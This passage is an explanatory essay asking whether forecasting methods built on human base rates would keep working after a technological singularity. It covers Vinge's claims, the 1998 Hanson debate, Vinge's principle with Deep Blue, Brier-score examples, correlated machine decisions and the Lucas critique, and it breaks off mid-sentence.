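# Would forecasting still work in a world run mostly by non-human intelligences?

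## What the claim says and what it would take to test it

Forecasting means estimating in advance how likely an event is, mostly by looking at how similar events turned out before. In politics, economics and technology, the record forecasters use is largely one of human choices. Several writers have argued that forecasting would fail after the technological singularity, the point at which technology produces minds more capable than ours. The best known of them is Vernor Vinge, a novelist who taught mathematics and computer science. The argument applies most directly to the world after the transition, the change after which non-human intelligences make most of the consequential decisions. If this is right, methods based on past human behaviour would stop working in that world.

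Vinge first met the problem as a fiction writer. In 1966 the magazine *Analog* printed his "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee whose intelligence is raised to the human level. The natural sequel was a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. Vinge tried something like it, but the editor, John Campbell, turned it down, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." GreaterWrong's *Vinge law* reproduces Vinge's account of the episode and his conclusion that, with the creation of intelligences greater than our own, history reaches "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He began calling this place a singularity at an AI conference in 1982. In an interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled that he was thinking of a black hole, from which an observer can get only a few kinds of information.

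The statement most people quote came a decade later, in a talk at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence would be a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that has four years left. He got those dates by extending the trend in computer hardware, so he considered ordinary extrapolation good enough to date the event and expected it to fail only afterward.

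### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" has since picked up other meanings, some of which have little to do with prediction. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings and sorted the main ones into three groups: accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had already identified nearly the same three schools of thought, and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

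The accelerating-change school, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological advances help produce further advances, so progress speeds up. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, which allow people to predict when particular inventions will arrive. The intelligence-explosion school goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and could design one better than itself. Its strong claim is that each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process runs into physical limits.

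Yudkowsky called Vinge's school of thought the Event Horizon. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so better brains would make a future different in kind. Its strong claim is that predicting what a mind will do requires being at least as smart as that mind, so the future will be wholly unpredictable once minds smarter than ours exist.

The core claims support one another, but as Yudkowsky pointed out, the strong ones conflict. Extending today's curve of chip performance to 2099 assumes that prediction keeps working through the arrival of superhuman minds, which the strong Event Horizon claim denies. Evidence for fast progress is therefore not evidence for unpredictability, and the two need separate tests. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, notes that people have used "singularity" inconsistently and that researchers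 in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) now rarely use it.

Sandberg's description of the prediction horizon is also ambiguous because it allows for two causes, rapid change and the emergence of superhuman intelligence. Either could occur without the other, and they would damage forecasts in different ways.

### How forecasters work and how to score them

A forecaster usually starts from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. To estimate whether a prime minister will leave office within a year, the forecaster might look at other prime ministers and find 25 departures in every 100 years in office. The set of past cases is called the reference class, and choosing it takes judgement. The rate might be 35 in 100 for leaders of coalition governments and 10 in 100 for leaders in their first year. The forecaster then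 adjusts for whatever is particular to the case, such as a scandal or an election due in the spring.

That 25 percent holds because prime ministers age, their parties tire of them, and human voters get a regular chance to remove them. A human regularity is a pattern in past events that holds because the people deciding had human minds, lifespans and institutions. The orbit of a planet and the energy it takes to melt a tonne of steel are not human regularities.

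A single forecast is hard to judge, because someone who gave 70 percent to an event that didn't happen may still have estimated the odds correctly. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events they give a 70 percent chance will occur. But calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. A person who answers "25 percent" for every prime minister will be well calibrated as long as the base rate stays at 25 percent, but their forecasts won't help anyone identify which prime ministers are in trouble.

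The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities $p_i$ and the outcomes $o_i$, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Here is an invented case with four prime ministers, one of whom left office.

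| Prime minister | Forecast of leaving | Outcome | Squared error | Squared error of a flat 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5625 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.0625 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.0625 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0625 |
| Brier score | | | 0.1375 | 0.1875 |

The last column is a naive baseline, a rule that anyone could apply without thought. Skill is improvement over that baseline, and the usual measure is one minus the ratio of the two scores: $1 - 0.1375/0.1875 \approx 0.27$. The forecaster got rid of about 27 percent of the baseline's error. Zero would mean no improvement, and a negative number would mean that the flat rule did better. (Four questions are far too few to separate skill from luck.)

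Forecasting skill normally falls further into the future. The prediction horizon can be measured as how far ahead forecasts can reach before they do no better than a stated naive baseline.

The word "stated" matters a great deal after a transition, because the baseline may become inaccurate too. Suppose machines take over the office of prime minister and the yearly rate of departure drops from 25 percent to 2. A person who knows nothing about any particular leader and always answers "10 percent" would show a skill of 0.64 against the old base rate, but about −0.33 against the new one. Beating a baseline from the human era would therefore prove very little. A fair test would use either equal probabilities for every outcome or a rate measured since the change.

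### Four versions of the claim

People who say that prediction would fail have meant at least four things by it. From strongest to weakest:

1. Nothing can be known about the world after the transition.
2. That world is harder to understand in kind, and not just in degree.
3. The prediction horizon shrinks in clock time, because more happens in each year.
4. Only the methods that rest on human regularities fail.

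The claim of total ignorance, Yudkowsky's strong Event Horizon claim, is the easiest of the four versions to refute. He illustrated it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To predict its moves, you would have to play at its level. People could refute the claim by writing down forecasts on one set of open questions about the world after the transition and doing reliably better than if they had given every answer equal probability. Supporting it would be much harder, because forecasts would have to show no skill on any kind of question at any range, including questions about physical quantities, and even then a better method might turn up the next year. The LessWrong entry on the thesis observes that the argument from Deep Blue does not rule out every prediction. Vinge did not keep to total ignorance either, since his 1993 essay forecasts that superhuman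 minds will exchange thoughts at bandwidths far above speech.

When others pressed him, Vinge settled on something closer to the second version. In an email discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he reduced his view to two points. Superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. In the slides for a later talk (Vinge, 2005), he wrote "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". His favourite illustration was that Mark Twain, brought forward to the present, would grasp how the world works in a day or two, whereas no amount of explanation would help a goldfish.

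This version is hard to score because understanding something is different from being able to predict it. Seismologists understand earthquakes fairly well but cannot say when the next one will strike, and a sailor can read the tides off a printed table without knowing what causes them. The Twain story still suggests a test, because Twain can learn and the goldfish can't. Researchers could give experts the full record of what machine-run firms and agencies have decided, along with any available explanations, and ask them to forecast decisions they have not seen. If their scores rise with study, they are in Twain's position. If the scores stay flat despite long study and good teaching, that would be evidence for Vinge's claim. The result would also depend on who takes the test. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) includes a 2008 interview in which Vinge recalled the roboticist Hans Moravec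 telling him that the change would look smooth to anyone who was growing smarter along with it.

Faster change alone would be enough to shrink the forecasting horizon, even if the minds driving it were not strange to us. Vinge wrote that developments people had put "a million years" away would probably arrive within a century. If the pace of change rises by a factor $k$ and forecasts stay good for the same amount of change, a horizon of $H$ years becomes $H/k$ years. With a tenfold speed-up, a five-year horizon drops to six months. Vinge's million years was a figure of speech, but taken literally it implies a 10,000-fold speed-up, which would cut five years to a little over four hours.

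One could test this version by plotting forecasting skill against how far ahead the forecasts look, before and after the transition. The later curve should have the same shape but be compressed toward the present, and the two curves should roughly match if the horizontal axis measures change, such as doublings of the economy, instead of years. It would count against this version if forecasts stayed accurate for the same number of years ahead as before, or if they failed even at the shortest range, because speed alone cannot explain that failure.

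The fourth version, that some regularities can fail while others hold, is the narrowest and the most useful to a working forecaster. Vinge wrote of a "throwing-away of all the human rules", and in his 2005 slides he described a singularity in mathematics as a place where "some regularity property is lost". Testing this version means sorting forecasting methods by their inputs. One group uses base rates for wars, elections and terms of office, along with surveys of what people intend to do. The other reasons from energy, materials and cost. The version is right if the first group loses its skill after the transition and the second keeps it. It is wrong if human base rates still work after humans have handed over control, and too weak if both groups fail.

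The pace of change and the kind of mind in charge can affect forecasting separately. If humans still ran the world but events moved ten times faster, the forecasting horizon would be shorter, but patterns in human behavior would still hold. A slow handover to machines might keep the horizon long for physical quantities but make base rates useless for politics.

### What counts as "most decisions", and the condition

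More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* quotes Vinge as saying, in about 1997, that the world "will be driven by those other intelligences". Whether they drive it depends on their share of decisions, which one can count by number, by the money at stake or by their effect on people's lives. These measures can give different results. A program that places a million small orders a day makes more decisions than a central bank's rate-setting committee, but its decisions don't matter more. Delegation makes the share even harder to measure. When a person picks the goal and a machine picks every step toward it, the machine's share depends on whether one counts goals or steps.

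The share of decisions made by machines also differs by domain. Machines already make most of the decisions in a few narrow fields, while courts and cabinets still consist of people. Forecasts might therefore fail in freight pricing years before they fail in diplomacy, and there may never be a single date for the transition. This unevenness makes the claim easier to test. If non-human decision-makers make base rates unreliable, base rates should be least reliable in the fields where those decision-makers have the largest share, and researchers can check for that before any general transition.

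The question is how well forecasting would work if the transition happened, not whether it will happen. Vinge called the singularity "not at all a sure thing" in 2005. In the 1998 discussion, he ranked as second most likely a future in which people never learn to manage complex software and no singularity occurs. He also distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard one, which might be over in less than a hundred hours. In a soft takeoff, forecasters could register questions and follow their scores as the machine share rose. In a hard takeoff, they would have only the indirect evidence they had gathered beforehand.

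## Can a lesser mind predict a greater one?

Nobody can score forecasts from a world that doesn't exist yet, so most of the debate has been about what a weaker mind can know about a stronger one. Writers use two arguments to claim that we couldn't predict minds smarter than ours: an analogy with animals and a short proof about chess. They often treat the two as one argument, but each supports a different conclusion, and the proof is much stronger.

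### The goldfish analogy

For decades, Vinge's stock example was a goldfish that could never learn how our world works. In *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012), an interview with *Wired*, he used it to distinguish the singularity from ordinary technical change. Earlier inventions also had consequences that nobody expected, but people could understand them once they arrived. If the new minds are as far beyond us as we are beyond a goldfish, we won't understand the consequences even afterward. Vinge had made the same comparison with the lower animals in his 1993 essay, and he sometimes drew an absolute conclusion from it. Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, quotes him as saying that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

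The analogy assumes that minds lie on something like a single scale, where understanding fails across a wide enough gap, and that the gap above us is that wide. Vinge never settled on a width. He sometimes narrowed the gap by writing of a chimpanzee instead of a goldfish, but in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) he widened it, calling later events "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". A chimpanzee in a zoo can learn which keeper brings the food and roughly when, which is a fairly good forecast about a smarter species, but a flatworm can't do anything of the kind. So even someone who accepts the analogy can't tell from it how much forecasting skill would be left.

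### Vinge's principle

The chess argument is called Vinge's principle. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains it using Deep Blue. If an ordinary player could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, they could play those moves against a grandmaster and be as strong as Deep Blue. Ordinary players aren't that strong, so none of them can predict all of its moves. The people who wrote the program couldn't either, because building something that played better than they did meant giving up knowing in advance what it would play.

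The reasoning is sound, but it shows only that a weaker player can't predict every exact action of an agent that is better in the field. A beginner can still predict some moves, such as when a king is in check and has only one legal escape. Arbital adds that the principle may fail in very simple, closed domains, because people may already know the best play. For example, a bright child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could not find better moves.

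A person could predict every move Deep Blue makes, without understanding any of them, by running a copy of it on a second computer. Predicting every move would still require playing as well as Deep Blue, but the person and the computer can do that together, so the limit applies to unaided minds.

### The 1998 debate

The fullest argument over the goldfish comparison took place in 1998. Robin Hanson, an economist, thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version alone (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technology. Vinge noticed that people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a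 machine as smart as a human, while this group mostly doubted that such a machine's successors would be unknowable.

Hanson objected to placing goldfish, humans and superhumans on a single scale. A goldfish fails to understand us, he argued, because it can't think abstractly. Our ancestors crossed a threshold when they acquired general language, and in theories of logic and computation there is a sharp line at about the same place, between narrow systems and general ones that can express a wide range of claims. The goldfish is on one side of that line, and humans and superhumans are both on the other. How well one general mind can understand another would then depend mainly on how much it knows about minds, and people already know a fair amount from computer science, neuroscience and the study of animals. Hanson admitted that the best account of the new minds might need concepts nobody has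 developed yet, but he saw little reason to think that no one could explain those concepts to us. He added that a group can often understand what one person can't. He expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee the further ahead we look, as it always has, and saw no sign of an abrupt limit.

Damien Sullivan, another contributor, reached a similar conclusion from computer science. A universal computer can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. People with pencil and paper seem able to do this too, since they can follow any program one step at a time. Sullivan therefore compared the gap between us and a superintelligence to the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. A difference in kind would be more like the gap between a computer and a wristwatch. He thought that believing in such a gap above us was a matter of faith, but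 acknowledged that he might never know if he was wrong.

Universality is weak support for forecasting, because a forecast has a deadline. The programmer Hal Finney mentioned that Deep Blue could look at billions of chess positions (Finney and colleagues). A person checking one position per second without sleeping would need about 32 years to check a billion. An earlier post to the same list, *Re: The Singularity*, imagined an old processor trying to crack the codes of a much newer one that changes them every day. The old processor eventually succeeds, but by then the answer is out of date. That may count as understanding, as the post claimed, but it's useless as a forecast. Hanson and Sullivan made a decent case that we could eventually understand what superhuman minds had done, but they did much less to show that we could predict it.

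Finney concluded that we might be right about a few coarse features of much greater minds. The argument starts from the common comparison that a posthuman will be to a human as a human is to an insect, which people often take to mean that we will understand nothing. Finney pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, so the comparison has to be about something they do have, which is a working model of their surroundings. A butterfly behaves as if any large animal might be a threat, and it is right about humans to the extent that some people do chase butterflies with nets. Lice and cockroaches model us well enough to live off us. None of these insects can predict what a person will say, but their models cover the parts of human behaviour that matter to them.

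This is a better use of the animal analogy than Vinge's, but it has a weakness that matters for forecasting. Natural selection fitted the butterfly's instincts to a long run of past encounters, so they amount to a base rate. They work while large animals behave as they have before, but they don't prepare the butterfly for something new, such as insecticide. We also see only the species whose instincts happened to be good enough. Species with badly wrong models of humans may have died out.

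The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that Vinge's claim was too strong. He took unpredictability to mean that nobody could ever obtain knowledge about the world after the singularity, not just that we have little of it now. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they couldn't anticipate how any present action would affect the world after it. The claim could still be true, but it is inconsistent to hold it while urging others to prepare, as Vinge did. In his reply, Vinge wrote that if the takeoff is soft, speculating about superhumans is "a matter of life and death", which implies that such speculation can do better than chance.

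Bostrom also distinguished knowing what posthuman experience feels like from predicting what posthumans will do, which the goldfish analogy conflates. Suppose we knew that posthumans would fill the universe with the greatest possible pleasure. We would have no idea what that pleasure felt like, and in this respect we would be like the goldfish, but we could still predict much of what they would do to bring it about. Bostrom thought forecasters could reason this way from the values of whoever built the first superintelligence.

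Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, found three separate hypotheses in Vinge's picture:

- **Dominant AI:** within a few decades, machines will dominate every area of life where human superiority used to matter.
- **Incomprehensibility:** if that happens, we can make no predictions past that point.
- **Defeatism:** new technology will make possible anything the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in trying to predict.

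He considered the first highly questionable. Humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly need different things. Superintelligent machines might likewise take over a niche that people don't occupy. In the areas of life left to people, human behaviour would then be about as predictable as before.

Nielsen disputed the idea that a world run by greater minds would be incomprehensible to us. He argued that prediction requires only good reason for giving different futures different probabilities. Before the American election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified giving Clinton a very high probability. Even one well-founded departure from equal odds counts as prediction. Nielsen's examples came from physics, such as the apparent impossibility of sending signals faster than light. He was much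 less confident about social, political and economic institutions, which forecasters struggle to predict even in a world run by people. Forecasters also rely most on human base rates for these subjects, so his argument gives reason to reject total ignorance about such a world but no reassurance about forecasting its politics.

In 1998 Yudkowsky took the opposite position from his later one. He argued that people picture the future by carrying over assumptions from the present, and that these assumptions rest on evolution, everyday physics and game theory as it applies to mortals. He thought none of them would hold after the singularity. Asked what life would be like then, he answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He also proposed a test, by which an argument about that world is good only if you could program it into an AI that starts with no human assumptions.

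The test holds up better than the conclusion that no principle survives. The yearly rate at which prime ministers leave office would fail the test, as would any human regularity, but "computation takes energy" would pass. Yudkowsky's own case against everyday physics was a prediction. He pointed out that a basketball in flight makes very wasteful use of matter that could be computing, and expected superintelligences to replace the ball with a simulation. That reasoning assumes that the deeper laws of physics still hold and that the new minds care about efficiency. He even expected Earth and the Sun to become computing hardware, which is inconsistent with believing that no principle survives.

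### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only intuitions. He still found a "mild form" of his claim, about "qualitatively less understandable" progress, very credible. But he admitted that a view like Hanson's had been growing on him for five or ten years. He could now imagine a superhuman that resembled a person with extraordinarily good intuition. An enormous society of simpler processes would sort and connect information, and the part above them that made the decisions might be not much deeper than a human being. He also granted Nielsen that some clearly stated goals would stay out of reach even for superhumans.

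In a post to the list that Finney and colleagues preserve, an exasperated Hanson wrote "O.K. Uncle" and complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did. But three days later, in *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) explained that he didn't want to replace the word "singularity" with the gentler "horizon" because people had met technological horizons before, and human minds had always been flexible enough to cope with them. He still thought the coming change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human.

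Vinge's other reason was that "horizon" suggests that whoever crosses it remains the same person. He had been looking at distributed computer systems, where the processes doing the work constantly change. If such a system grew until some of its processes were as capable as people, he found it hard to see what would be left of the idea of a lasting self. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child.

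A base rate for how often leaders leave office assumes that someone holds the office and remains the same individual over time. If decision-makers merge and divide from hour to hour, a question such as "Will this leader still be in charge next year?" may have no answer, even for an observer who knows everything that happens. Forecasters would have to ask about other things, such as how much energy a region uses or whether a contract pays out.

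Vinge did not stick to the mild form. In a 2003 interview with Blaschke for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, he said that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it, and that his opinions hadn't changed substantially. In 2007 he made the flatworm comparison and said that the singularity makes long-term thinking impractical. In 1998 he seems to have conceded much more about what he could defend than about what he believed.

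### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Vinge's principle is easier to examine than the goldfish, because chess has exact rules and a clear result. Imagine an amateur waiting for Deep Blue to open a game. White has 20 legal first moves. The amateur has no idea which one is coming and gives each of them 5 percent. These forecasts are certain to be well calibrated, since exactly one of the 20 moves will happen. If we treat each move as a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the same whatever Deep Blue plays:

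$$\frac{(0.05-1)^2 + 19\,(0.05-0)^2}{20} = 0.0475$$

A second opponent, which Arbital calls RandomBlue, picks each move by drawing at random from the amateur's forecast of what Deep Blue would do in the same position. If the amateur gives each of 20 moves a 5 percent chance, RandomBlue is equally likely to play any of them. The amateur's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both opponents, and so is the score. This remains true in every later position, because RandomBlue always uses the amateur's forecast to choose its move.

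The amateur can still forecast who will win. Anyone would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random. Suppose the amateur gives Deep Blue a 99 percent chance of winning and RandomBlue 1 percent, then plays ten games against each. If the amateur loses every game to Deep Blue and wins every game against RandomBlue, the forecasts get a Brier score of 0.0001. The move forecasts are the same for both opponents, so someone who relied only on them would have to give both the same chance of winning. Their best choice would be 50 percent, which scores 0.25. The amateur's improvement on that score comes entirely from knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win and is good at it.

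This state of mind is Vingean uncertainty, in which we are unsure what a smarter agent will do and fairly sure what result it will get. It shows up most clearly after a surprise. Suppose the amateur knows a little more chess, and in some later position gives 40 percent to an obvious capture and 1 percent to a move that gives away the queen. Deep Blue gives away the queen. It chooses whichever move its search rates highest, so if it played $z$, then

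$$EU[z] > EU[y] \quad \text{for every other legal move } y$$

where $EU$ is the program's estimate of how good a move is for winning. The amateur had put $z$ near the bottom. It must be worth far more than it looked, and probably more than the capture would have been, so the amateur expects to lose sooner than before. When RandomBlue gives away its queen in the same position, the amateur concludes that a one-in-a-hundred draw has come up, and expects to win sooner. The same move, with the same probability beforehand, is bad news from one opponent and good news from the other.

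Strictly speaking, the amateur's beliefs contradict each other. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves:

$$P(m_1,\dots,m_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(m_t \mid m_1,\dots,m_{t-1})$$

An opponent's chance of winning is the sum of these products over all the games it wins. The amateur plays the same way against both opponents. If the forecasts for Deep Blue and RandomBlue also agree in every position, then the products and their sums are equal, so the two must have the same chance of winning.

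The amateur never notices the contradiction because the sum is too long to compute. With 20 choices at each of 40 turns, one side has $20^{40}$ possible sequences of moves, or about $10^{52}$. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would know every consequence of its own beliefs, which philosophers call logical omniscience. It would do the sum, see that its forecasts implied Deep Blue chose its moves at random, and correct them. It could also work out the best move in every position, so it would play at least as well as Deep Blue and would not be forecasting a better player. Only a reasoner with limited computing power, which includes every actual forecaster, can be in the amateur's position.

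Yudkowsky had worked through the same idea in *Belief in Intelligence* with human players. He was too weak at chess to tell Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, from an ordinary grandmaster by guessing their moves, because he would guess the same move for both in any position. But his belief that Kasparov was better let him forecast that the game would end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov, and a loss would have refuted that forecast. In his everyday example, a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict each turn, but you are confident enough that you'll reach the airport to have booked a flight.

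Readers of the essay objected that an outcome can be predictable when the steps are not, even without intelligence. A pinball ends up in the hole at the bottom whatever route it takes. Another reader answered that the odds of every bounce are enough to predict where the ball will end up. Predicting that Kasparov will win requires knowing that he is trying to, and the odds of his individual moves are not enough. A third reader offered a closer comparison, a thermostat set to 20 °C. The temperature is easy to forecast, but nobody can say when the heating will switch on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. That reader thought there was nothing mysterious about this, because the actions vary in whatever way keeps the result steady.

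### Unknown goals and many agents

The airport forecast depends on three facts that Yudkowsky listed about the driver. The driver has to want you to catch the flight, plan well enough to get you there, and know the city. You don't need to know the route, or even where the journey began. In chess, the rule book supplies the goal, and past results show a player's ability. A new kind of mind might have neither a stated goal nor past results. Arbital suggests inferring the goal from outcomes. If an agent's earlier actions all led to outcomes that fit one short description, it may be aiming for such outcomes, and we can expect more of them. This can work, but it needs a record of the agent's behaviour, so it helps little in the first days after a sudden change.

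Even when we know an agent's goal, we can only make a coarse forecast. "Deep Blue wins" covers a vast number of final positions. It doesn't tell us whether the white pawn on the edge of the board will survive, because Deep Blue keeps or gives up pawns according to what helps it win. Similarly, the passenger can't tell whether the car will pass a particular bakery. As an agent gets more capable, the results it aims at become easier to forecast, but its side effects may become harder to forecast. Many of the questions people would most want answered after a transition, about their jobs, towns or laws, could be about side effects.

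Each of these examples also has one agent that is stronger than whatever stands in its way. Suppose a heater set to 24 °C and an air conditioner set to 18 °C share a room. Even if we know both settings and both machines work, we can't tell the temperature from the settings alone. It will probably be somewhere between 18 and 24 °C, depending on which machine is more powerful. Likewise, if Deep Blue plays a copy of itself, knowing that each program is trying to win doesn't help predict the winner. If $n$ equally capable agents compete for a single prize, a forecaster who knows only their goals would give each a $1/n$ chance of winning. Someone who knew nothing about them would make the same forecast, so its skill is zero.

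A world run mostly by non-human intelligences could easily involve many agents rather than a single opponent. They might differ in strength, form alliances, and make and break bargains. Forecasting the result would require knowing which agents are stronger and what rules they follow, and Vingean uncertainty provides neither. Sullivan was more hopeful in a post that Finney and colleagues include. Companies already build things that no single person fully understands, such as a Boeing 747. If human beings dissolved into a soup of shared thinking ability, he wrote, no novelist could tell stories about it, but an economist might record only a modest rise in national output. A total can stay steady even when nobody can follow the parts. However, his example depends on a market that still works, in which agents trade instead of fight.

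### What argument alone can settle

Some people in the 1998 debate could see how little evidence they had. In the last message that Finney and colleagues reproduce, Mitchell Porter joked that he had listed the possibilities and flipped a coin, and had learned that a superintelligence would be fundamentally incomprehensible. Yudkowsky wrote a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which each expert sees the singularity in terms of his own field. The mathematician sees models break down, and the economist sees rapid but knowable growth.

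Some of this question can be settled by argument alone. Chess is a counterexample to the claim that a lesser mind can predict nothing about a greater one. Vinge's principle is also a matter of logic, and no experiment will enable a weak player to foresee every move of a strong one. The arguments left open whether superhuman minds would use concepts that nobody could teach us. Hanson saw no reason to expect this and Vinge's intuition was that they would, but neither had evidence.

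Argument also can't establish how much skill is lost between the two extremes, which a working forecaster needs to know. Chess would be an easy place to measure it. Researchers could show amateurs unfinished games between a strong program and a much stronger one, and ask them to predict the next move, whether the queens will be gone by move 30, whether a certain pawn will survive, and who will win. Theory predicts that the amateurs would score poorly on the next move and well on the winner, but it makes no definite prediction about the queens or the pawn.

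## Why statistics drawn from human behaviour could stop working

Forecasters can use a base rate without any theory of minds, but it stays accurate only while the same process produces the new cases as produced the old ones. In statistical terms, Vinge's claim is that the transition would change this process, because different decision-makers would be causing the events.

Suppose the record shows that states retaliate in 80 percent of cases when another state attacks their interests, and that people made every decision in the record. Machines then take over a share $s$ of these decisions and retaliate at a rate $q$ that nobody has measured. If the remaining people behave as before, the overall rate is

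$$r = 0.8(1-s) + qs$$

Since $q$ could be anything from 0 to 1, $r$ lies between $0.8(1-s)$ and $0.8(1-s)+s$. The last column below gives the expected Brier score of a forecaster who keeps answering "80 percent" if the machines never retaliate.

| Machines' share of decisions | Lowest overall rate | Highest overall rate | Brier score of "80 percent" at the lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
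| 0.1 | 72% | 82% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 90% | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 98% | 0.59 |

The width of the range equals the machines' share of decisions. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, and in the worst case the old base rate does worse than that once machines make more than about 19 percent of the decisions. If machines also retaliate 80 percent of the time, the old rate stays correct whatever their share. The range therefore reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about $q$, and behaviour may not change much.

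A forecaster with some reason to put $q$ between 60 and 90 percent could narrow the last range to between 62 and 89 percent. Evidence from language models gives little support to the guess that machines trained on human writing will act like people, or to the guess that capable machines will act like the rational players of game theory. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of how these models choose between risky options, reports systematic gaps between their behaviour and people's. It also reviews earlier work on strategic games, which generally found that strong reasoning ability does not reliably make a model play as game theory prescribes.

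### When the agents are copies

Even a forecaster who knew $q$ exactly could have trouble predicting totals. An insurer can't tell which drivers will crash this year but can estimate the number of crashes quite closely, because whether one driver crashes has little to do with whether another does. If the drivers were copies of one program, they might all make the same mistake on the same icy morning.

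The effect depends on the correlation $\rho$ between any two decisions, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. Let each of $N$ decisions have variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of their sum contains $N$ terms of $\sigma^2$, one for each decision, and $N(N-1)$ terms of $\rho\sigma^2$, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by $N^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right]$$

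As $N$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays at $\rho\sigma^2$, so adding agents can't push the variance below that. The following results are for 10,000 yes-or-no decisions at even odds, where $\sigma^2$ is 0.25.

| Correlation between decisions | Standard deviation of the average | Equivalent number of independent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 99 |
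| 0.1 | 0.16 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 2 |

If the agents decide independently, the share saying yes will almost certainly fall between 49 and 51 percent. A correlation of 0.5 would arise if each agent followed one shared coin toss about 71 percent of the time and tossed its own coin otherwise. The share saying yes would then be close to either 85 or 15 percent, depending on the shared toss. A forecaster who says "50 percent" about each agent would still be well calibrated over many such occasions, but could no longer usefully predict the total on any one of them.

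If each agent copies the shared toss only a tenth of the time, the correlation is just 0.01, but the total is ten times as uncertain as before. People copy one another too, as bank runs show, so the human correlation was never zero. The correlation between machines could easily be higher, since one company can run a single model in millions of places. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) found that language models in simulated markets varied less in their behaviour than human participants. Copying can also help forecasters, because anyone who can run one copy through a situation beforehand learns a good deal about how all the others will respond.

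### Structural breaks

A structural break is a change in the process that generates the data, after which a model fitted to earlier data misleads. A model can also be poor without a structural break. If 25 percent of prime ministers leave office each year, a forecaster who ignores scandals and gives each one a 25 percent chance of leaving will miss some who are about to fall, but the forecasts can still be right on average. They will remain about as accurate as long as the process does not change.

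The most damaging kind of break is a shift in the average. If machines take over the office and departures drop from 25 percent a year to 2 percent, even someone who had understood every cause of the old departures would forecast 23 points too high on average until they revised their estimate. Many economic models make this worse because they assume a return to the past average, so their users keep forecasting a recovery to a level that is no longer normal. Changes that leave the average alone do less harm. If scandals came to matter more and elections less, but the yearly rate stayed at 25 percent, individual forecasts would get worse but would not be too high or too low on average.

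### The Lucas critique

Economists have argued for half a century about whether changing the rules people live under will break the statistics of their behaviour. The best-known statement is by the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Government economists at the time used large models that treated the economy as a fixed function,

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

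where $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ is policy, $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock, and $\theta$ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To compare two policies, they put each into the function and read off the results. Lucas objected that $\theta$ summarises the choices of households and firms, who make those choices partly by guessing what policy will be. A new policy changes the guesses, the guesses change the choices, and $\theta$ no longer has its old value. The comparison is then worthless, however well the model fitted the past.

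Lucas's most famous example was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for output and employment to be higher when inflation is higher. Suppose sellers see their own prices rise but can't tell at first whether customers want more of their product or all prices are going up. They produce more when prices rise by more than they expected:

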